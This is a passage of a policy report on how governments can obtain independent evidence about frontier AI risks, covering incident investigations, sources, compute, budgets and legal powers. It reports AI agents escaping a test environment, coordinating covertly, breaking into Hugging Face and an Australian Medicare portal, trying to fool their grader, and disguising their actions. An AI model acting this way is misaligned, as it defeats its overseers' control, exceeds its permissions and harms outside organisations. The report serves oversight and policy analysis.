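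None of the nine benchmarks measured help with biological weapons or how easily users can remove the safeguards, so the evaluation measures general ability more than risk. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that Hugging Face turned to when the commercial models refused. CAISI needed no company's permission to test these models, but the public still depends on the US government to release the findings, and the government no longer does so.

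### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave AI agents hacking tasks in a test environment that should have kept them off the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't notice until a week after the attack ended, so nearly everything outsiders first learned came from Hugging Face.

When Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had found that an autonomous AI system was behind the intrusion, but did not know which model was responsible or whose it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. By 20 July OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials while investigating its own systems and asked for help cancelling them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that Hugging Face had already cancelled them,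 which is how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

| Account | Date | What it added | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's first disclosure | 16 July | An AI system had broken in, and the company had recorded more than 17,000 of its actions | Whose model it was |
| OpenAI's first statement | 21 July | The agents were OpenAI's | Most dates and causes |
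| Hugging Face's technical report | Late July | Exact dates of the attack and the agents' steps inside its systems | How the agents had reached the internet |
| OpenAI's update | 28 July | The outside software whose flaw let the agents out, and four accounts they broke into on outside services | When OpenAI knew |
| OpenAI's full report | 26 August | Its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test | The exact prompt it gave the agents |
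| Investigation by METR and Redwood Research | 26 August | How the agents cooperated, and why they attacked | Events before 26 June and after 13 July |

Neither company could have written the full account alone, because Hugging Face could see what happened on its own systems but not where the agents had come from, and OpenAI had the agents' reasoning but had not been watching it closely enough. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) mainly contrasts the amount of detail the companies gave, 23 pages from Hugging Face and a short list from OpenAI.

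Hugging Face's first disclosure is the most independent of these accounts because the company wrote it without knowing that OpenAI was involved. Its technical report is a little less independent because OpenAI contributed to it. Cloud companies can also hold useful records. Modal, for example, confirmed that the agents had used its platform. Hugging Face then corrected its report to say that the agents had exploited a Modal customer's unprotected set-up and had not broken into Modal itself. An institute should therefore expect first reports to contain errors, and should give the date of the version it cites.

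Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement agencies by 16 July, when OpenAI did not know it was responsible. A government could have known about the attack before the developer did, but only if the police passed the report to the people who assess AI risk. A standing agreement to share such reports between an institute and its national police or cyber agency would cost almost nothing.

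### What METR's investigation added

METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' records at OpenAI's invitation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

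They also corrected a common explanation of the attack. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored their test worked, so that they could fool it. Some of their tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and they wrongly believed that the program would check how they had got each answer. Many reports said the agents were stealing the answers, but they had worked out how to produce those within hours of finding one another. Hugging Face could hardly have learned the motive from its logs, because it was in the agents' written reasoning, which only OpenAI had.

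The investigation was still far from independent evidence collection. OpenAI set the dates and could redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and interviewed nine researchers in some depth. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. Most of the records had small gaps, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that in total they covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July.

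The records could have been faulty. In about 7% of them, an agent had disguised some of what it was doing, though the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious. Agents had also broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board, but could not rule it out. Both of the main data sources came from OpenAI. Comparing the agents' records with Hugging Face's log of 17,000 actions would be a good check, since an agent would have had to alter both in the same way to escape notice.

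There was too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. Wijk and colleagues found that the model made mistakes and tended to favour the agents whose records it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied. An institute with its own computing budget could have repeated the analysis with another company's model.

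Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail as it did about the attack on Hugging Face, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes METR calling the arrangement an excellent precedent. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI had already accepted responsibility. The incident became public through Hugging Face's disclosure, which OpenAI couldn't have prevented.

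### Employees as sources

A developer's employees know things that no outside record contains. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May, before the period OpenAI had asked the group to study. OpenAI had permitted these conversations. An employee who speaks without permission takes a much greater risk, because so few people may know about an unreleased model that the company can easily guess who talked.

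Companies can also use money to discourage staff from speaking out. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the terms in 2024 after journalists exposed them. Whistleblower laws now give some protection, but an institute should still give staff a way to contact it that avoids the company's email and liaison staff.

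An institute should vet an employee as carefully as US intelligence should have vetted Curveball. It is easy to confirm that someone worked for a company, but harder to establish whether they saw what they describe or heard about it from someone else. Analysts can ask for dates, documents and the names of others who were present, then ask again a month later. If three colleagues tell the same story, analysts need to find out whether they all heard it from one person.

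Sources may have reasons to exaggerate problems or play them down, so their motives need checking. Current employees usually hold equity, which gives them a reason to play problems down. Former employees may be angry or sincerely alarmed, or may still own shares. A source may refuse to meet government analysts because the law forbids it, so a refusal doesn't prove dishonesty, but the assessment should then give the claim low confidence and say that nobody has questioned the source. Even an honest employee sees only part of a large company, so this evidence is most useful for deciding what an institute should ask for.

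### Chips, power and data centres

Large AI systems need large data centres, which are hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI estimates their size from satellite images and building permits. Electricity contracts, orders for cooling equipment and chip makers' sales records provide further clues, and governments can often get them from suppliers without asking the developer.

If a data centre draws 150 megawatts, and each chip with its share of cooling and other equipment needs 1.5 kilowatts, the site can run about 100,000 chips. An analyst can work out how quickly that many chips could train a model of a given size, and so put an upper limit on what the site could have produced.

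An upper limit is useful for checking a developer's claims. METR relied on Anthropic's data to rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. An outside estimate that Anthropic's chip capacity had suddenly started growing much faster would have cast doubt on that conclusion, and one that matched the company's figures would have supported it.

But an image of a building doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a new model, running experiments or answering customers' questions. Developers also rent capacity from cloud companies, so several firms may share a site and one firm may use many. The overhead images of Iraq had the same limitation, so they helped inspectors choose a site but somebody still had to go inside.

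### Customers' own records

Businesses that use AI models keep logs of what they asked and what the model did. In one small example, Hugging Face reported the refusals it met when providers' safeguards were obstructing a security team. The providers had little reason to publicise this themselves. Customers' logs can also show whether a model behaves worse in real work than in tests. The two may differ because a model may recognise when it is being tested.

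A government can collect such logs from its own departments, since they are customers too. It could require each department to keep a sample and to report any case in which a model deceived a user or exceeded its instructions. The evidence would cover only the tasks that civil servants give to AI, and departments would have to remove personal information. Companies' logs would cover more tasks, but companies rarely want to admit that an AI system damaged their business, and those that do are not a representative sample. Analysts can therefore use customers' records to show that a kind of failure happens, but rarely to show how often.

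### Models that never leave the company

All these methods work poorly for a model that a developer uses only internally. Outsiders can't buy access to it or download it, and its training may look to them like any other use of a data centre. For example, outsiders knew of Anthropic's Model 2 mainly through the company.

The Hugging Face incident is a partial exception. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI said it had never intended for production. Outsiders learned of the model only because its agents broke into another company. If the agents had exchanged messages and tampered with their scores without leaving OpenAI's systems, Hugging Face would have had nothing to record. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted its researchers' access to it, so outsiders cannot test its behaviour.

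An institute can still look for mismatches. It should question a developer whose computing capacity has doubled without a notable release, or whose staff describe a tool that its published reports omit. Such a mismatch has many innocent explanations, and a company that grows smoothly and keeps its staff happy may show no mismatches. A lack of outside evidence about an internal model is therefore almost no evidence that the model is safe.

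### What a standing capability would cost

The AI Security Institute lists funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee approved a bill in June that would authorise $20 million a year until 2032 for its American counterpart, double the present $10 million. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it and acknowledged that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed.

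The cost of the collection work alone can be roughly estimated. In a test by Irregular, the AI Security Institute found that a single long attempt at a hacking challenge cost under $1 for easy tasks, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. Suppose an institute tests 20 models a year in five subject areas, making 3,000 attempts per model in each area, and two-thirds of the attempts cost $20 and the rest $100. Each set of 3,000 attempts would cost $140,000, and the 100 sets would cost $14 million a year. The other figures in the table, apart from METR's, are guesses that a budget office should replace.

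| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 people at $300,000 each, including overheads | $12 million |
| Testing released and downloadable models | 100 sets of tests at $140,000 | $14 million |
| Analysing incidents | Five investigations, each using about $400,000 of model time, as METR's did | $2 million |
| Secure facilities | Private servers and rooms for secret test questions and victims' logs | $5 million |
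| Outside data | Satellite images, trade and electricity records | $2 million |
| Legal cover | Outside lawyers for the institute and its sources | $1 million |
| Total | | $36 million |

That is more than three times what the American centre now receives and about two-fifths of the British budget. The total depends most on the cost of testing, and would rise to $64 million if longer tasks tripled the price of each attempt. Britain would need to add much less because AISI already has many of the testers, although it would have to move some of them from work on pre-deployment access.

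The 40 staff might include 20 model testers, eight investigators who can read security logs, five analysts of chips and data centres, four people who handle human sources and three lawyers. Testers are the hardest to recruit because developers pay them far more. Secure facilities matter because victims' logs contain passwords and customers' data. Hugging Face kept such data inside the company by analysing its attacker's actions with a downloadable model on its own machines. An institute could promise to keep victims' data in-house only if it had suitable servers.

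Who pays also affects whether the evidence counts as independent. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that Britain will give AISI an additional £120 million and spend £100 million on a new AI biosecurity laboratory. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide the laboratory with up to £200 million in resources, twice the government's contribution. If the companies could withdraw those resources, the laboratory's findings about their models would not be independent of them, even if its work were excellent. Britain's commercial interests need watching too. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented the spending as part of a package that would also help British AI firms grow.

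Legal protection is the cheapest item in the table but may be the hardest to arrange. Testers who try to break a released model's safeguards may breach the terms they accepted as customers. Victims may hesitate to share logs that contain other people's data, and employees need to know what they may lawfully hand over. An institute can resolve some of these problems through written agreements with police, cloud companies and government departments, but it can't use them to gain access to an unreleased model if the owner refuses.

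## Legal powers to demand access and disclosure

An AI safety institute needs the backing of a law, not just a written agreement, to get access to an unreleased model when the owner refuses. The European Union spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to demand access and fine companies that refuse, while US and UK officials still mostly have to rely on companies to agree.

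| Jurisdiction | What officials can demand | What they can only ask for |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Documents, answers, access to a model and changes to it | Information about models that the AI Act may not cover |
| US federal government | Nothing, under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it |
| California | A published safety framework and incident reports within 15 days | A model to test |
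| New York, from January 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | A model to test |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Similar disclosures, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | A model to test |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to advanced AI models | Early access, under voluntary agreements |

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Officials usually begin by requesting documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, they may ask for the documents the Act requires a company to write and any other information they need to judge whether it is complying. Each request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

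If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows this when the Office is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, which date from 20 July. Officials may require access to a model's weights and source code and to the servers it runs on, up to everything the company's own employees can see. They may also require the company to switch off logs that would show it how they test.

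The same rules address some of private evaluators' conflicts of interest. When the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. Accenture, which Anthropic pays to evaluate Claude, would be a poor candidate. Only the employee-like access that Anthropic voluntarily gave METR comes close to what the Commission can demand.

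The European Commission can also act on what it finds. Its options under *Article 93* include asking a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

The legal texts allow the AI Office to restrict models from the European market, although Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI advisory council, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that it could not. He added that a restriction might achieve little if the model stayed available on the internet, which seems right for downloadable models.

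The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe that only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. MLex reports that the Commission has sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. With 40 safety staff, the office would have about one per company, which could be enough to handle the requests but not to test the companies' models as well.

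### The first investigations and the research exemption

The Commission's first cases concern AI agents that broke out of tests in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to The Next Web's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites a Euronews report.

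On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. According to The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The companies could argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development on models that a company has not put on the market or into service. Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but lawmakers presumably meant planned trials, not an agent that escaped by accident.

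The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks that if the exemption covers such escapes, the EU should amend the law.

Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, had tried to reconcile the relevant articles before the incidents, in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. He concluded that a company's internal use of a model arguably brings the model under the Act, unless the company built and uses it only for scientific research. Work on a model before the company puts it to use internally would arguably be exempt. He distinguished this from the simpler case of a model that the Act does cover, where the duty to assess serious risks extends back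 to the model's development, before its release.

On that reading, the exemption is easiest to argue for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI says it never meant for production. It would be much harder to argue for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, if OpenAI sells that model in Europe. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case if it focused on GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack. But that would leave a gap, because companies often run their riskiest tests on models that have no safeguards and that they never mean to sell.

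There is a good reason for some exemption, since without one a university group that trains an experimental model might have to document its risks to the same standard as OpenAI. The EU could keep the exemption for such work and withdraw it once a model reaches somebody else's systems, which is roughly when outsiders have an interest in knowing about its risks.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the National Security Agency and other agencies to design a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive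 Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and that some industry officials had wanted 14.

The government can't use the order to block a release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which the order can't be read to authorize mandatory licensing or "preclearance". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that a major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and 30 days could be too short to find a problem. The order provides no new money. Because its threshold concerns hacking, a model that could help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking might never reach it.

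A White House official said the agencies had completed the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the text on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), and there is no clear sign that it has done so since.

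Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, with some justification. A developer considering declining a voluntary review knows that, in the same month as the order, the government used other means to make Anthropic take two models offline. This pressure may well get the NSA the access it wants, but it does much less to help anyone who has to judge the resulting assessment, because the threshold, the test and the framework are all secret.

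### Three state laws

U.S. states have gone further than the federal government on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. A clause quoted by Pistillo also requires these developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from "internal use" of their models. The EU's AI law does not explicitly mention internal use.

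New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue, so the fine matters less than the bad publicity.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Officials in other states can compare a company's framework with its published reports, but an auditor should also be able to compare it with what the company did. How much the audits add will depend on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may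 see. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the audits will be a somewhat more careful version of the arrangement between Anthropic and Accenture.

### Britain's postponed bill

Labour promised binding regulation for the companies that develop the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would legislate to make voluntary testing agreements binding. It had still not done so when a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026.

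On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human control of AI that would cover disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Britain will pursue it while it chairs the G20 in 2027. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

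A statute would give AISI a right to test models that companies offer in Britain, so ministers would not have to rely on each company's goodwill. But it would not have settled the dispute of September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to hold back new models from AISI. A company facing both a British demand and an American request might launch later in Britain, or not at all. AISI might also lose some of the informal help that companies now give it out of goodwill.

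Neither objection seems strong enough to justify having no legal power. If AISI used such a power only when a company refused a request, the cooperative arrangements would stay in place, and the company would at least have to say who had told it to refuse. An international compact that included the United States could do more than a British law, but it is not yet clear whether the United States would join.

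### Would any of these laws have warned Australia?

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal while researching medical spending and retrieved public and non-public files. The portal is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

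OpenAI's security staff had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September they emailed a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, adds that three other government systems were potentially affected and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's Sam Altman about the late disclosure.

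The table applies the reporting rules to this case, counting from 12 August. The EU deadline comes from the code of practice for general-purpose models, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises.

| Rule | In force in June? | Would the breach have counted? | Report due by | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Probably not | 27 August | A California state office |
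| EU code of practice, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, but the Commission couldn't yet issue fines | Perhaps | 17 August | EU AI Office |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Probably not, if New York reads "critical safety incident" as California does | 15 August | A New York state office |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes | No, it creates no duty to report incidents | None | None |

California's law does not cover an agent that quietly copies government files, because it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A company's loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured, and a model that deceives its developer counts only in some circumstances. The EU rule fits better, but OpenAI could argue that the breach was not "serious" or that the research exemption applied.

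Even the fastest rule would have produced a report only 26 days before OpenAI's email, and that report would have gone to the wrong place, because none of these laws requires a company to tell a foreign government that an AI agent has broken into its systems. Most of the delay came before OpenAI found the breach, which took up to 54 days, and every reporting deadline starts when the company learns of an incident.

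A duty to notify the victim directly, through a contact that somebody monitors, would have helped more. So would a duty to search the records of agents with internet access soon after they run, rather than in a review weeks later. Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and could include both duties, although it might struggle to enforce the second against a company in San Francisco. The government can also fix its own part of the delay without a law, since it was entirely responsible for the time between OpenAI's email and word reaching the prime minister's office.

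### Why compulsion does not end dependence

Legal powers would solve some of the problems with voluntary evidence. A company could no longer quietly drop out when a result looked bad, and analysts could infer more when it didn't answer. In Grossman's example, an apple seller tells buyers the truth because he isn't allowed to lie. Fines for misleading answers would bring developers closer to that situation.

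A company still writes the documents that a regulator demands. The Commission's first request is for documents the developer drew up itself, which may include the same tests, thresholds and summaries that it would have published anyway. A fine can deter staff from making a close result look safer than it was, but it can't make a weak test better at finding a dangerous ability. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer would report a dangerous model as safe, and that half of those false reassurances come from staff misrepresenting results and half from honest testers who missed something. A perfectly effective fine would cut the chance to 20%. If the analyst initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model was dangerous, a reassuring report would now lower that to 5% instead of 9.5%. Removing the remaining false reassurances would take better tests, or someone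 other than the developer to run them.

Officials also have to know what to ask for. The Commission can demand a model's weights once it knows the model exists, but it usually first learns about a model that never leaves the company from the company itself. Even an honest answer is limited to what the company knows. If Australia had been able to compel OpenAI in early July to list every breach of an Australian system, OpenAI could probably have replied truthfully that it knew of none.

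The power to run an evaluation is much more useful to a regulator than the power to request documents. A regulator that tests a model with its own questions, on an account the company can't monitor, gets independent evidence of what the model can do. It still depends on the company to supply the right version of the model and to disclose whatever testing can't show.

### Inspectors, research centres and a waiting period

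Governments could rely less on developers' disclosures by keeping inspectors at the companies. Dario Amodei proposed something like this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside tests, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training runs. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

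The waiting period is the most original part. Nearly every other rule applies only once a model is released, so a company can use a model internally for months before anyone outside has a right to ask about it. A compulsory pause would give inspectors time with a system like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 when it starts to matter. It would work only if they could read the company's records of who had used the model and for what, to check that the company was waiting.

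Inspectors at OpenAI might have learned of the Medicare breach around 12 August, four weeks before the company wrote to Australia, and they could have asked much sooner whether anyone was searching the records of agent runs at all. They could not have read the billions of runs any faster than OpenAI's own staff did. Four inspectors at each of five American developers would cost about $6 million a year, at a guess of $300,000 each with overheads. This is small compared with any of the companies' budgets, but more than half of CAISI's total current funding.

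Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes bringing federally funded research centres into the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody with technical expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. The centres are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

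These centres would be better than evaluators that a developer picks and pays. They already have secure buildings and staff with clearances, so Liu thinks the extra time and expense would be manageable. But they depend on the Defense Department much as Accenture depends on its clients, and would have little reason to tell the department that a test it had sponsored was badly designed. Liu's proposal would make the government's judgement more reliable but give it no new right to evidence, so the centres would receive only the models that companies chose to submit.

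Companies object most strongly to the delay that a review causes. At the AI Security Institute's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete grows by about 7% in 14 days, 16% in 30 and 55% in 90. A developer that waited 90 days while a rival did not could fall noticeably behind, so a long review is fair only if it applies to every developer. A government might still want the longer review, because the tools that attackers can use improve at the same speed.

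Inspectors and research centres would hold confidential training methods and test results from several competing companies. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating such material in federal systems would make those systems a target for attackers. Inspecting the material at the companies would reduce that risk, but officials who can't take documents away would find it hard to justify their conclusions to ministers or anyone else.

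Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large developers ask for rules they can afford to follow so that smaller rivals can't compete. The charge has some force against the proposal to place evaluators inside laboratories, because Anthropic already hosts them and would be asking for a law that imposes its own practice on others. It is weaker against the waiting period and the power to block training, which would burden Anthropic as much as any other developer. A threshold like New York's $500 million could also be a simple way to spare small companies.

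Regulatory capture can also happen slowly, after the law has passed. Inspectors who spend years at one company come to share its assumptions and may hope for a job there. For this reason, American nuclear regulators move the inspectors they station at power plants after several years. AI inspectors would need a similar rule, and probably a ban on joining a company they had recently inspected, although the ban would make recruitment even harder.
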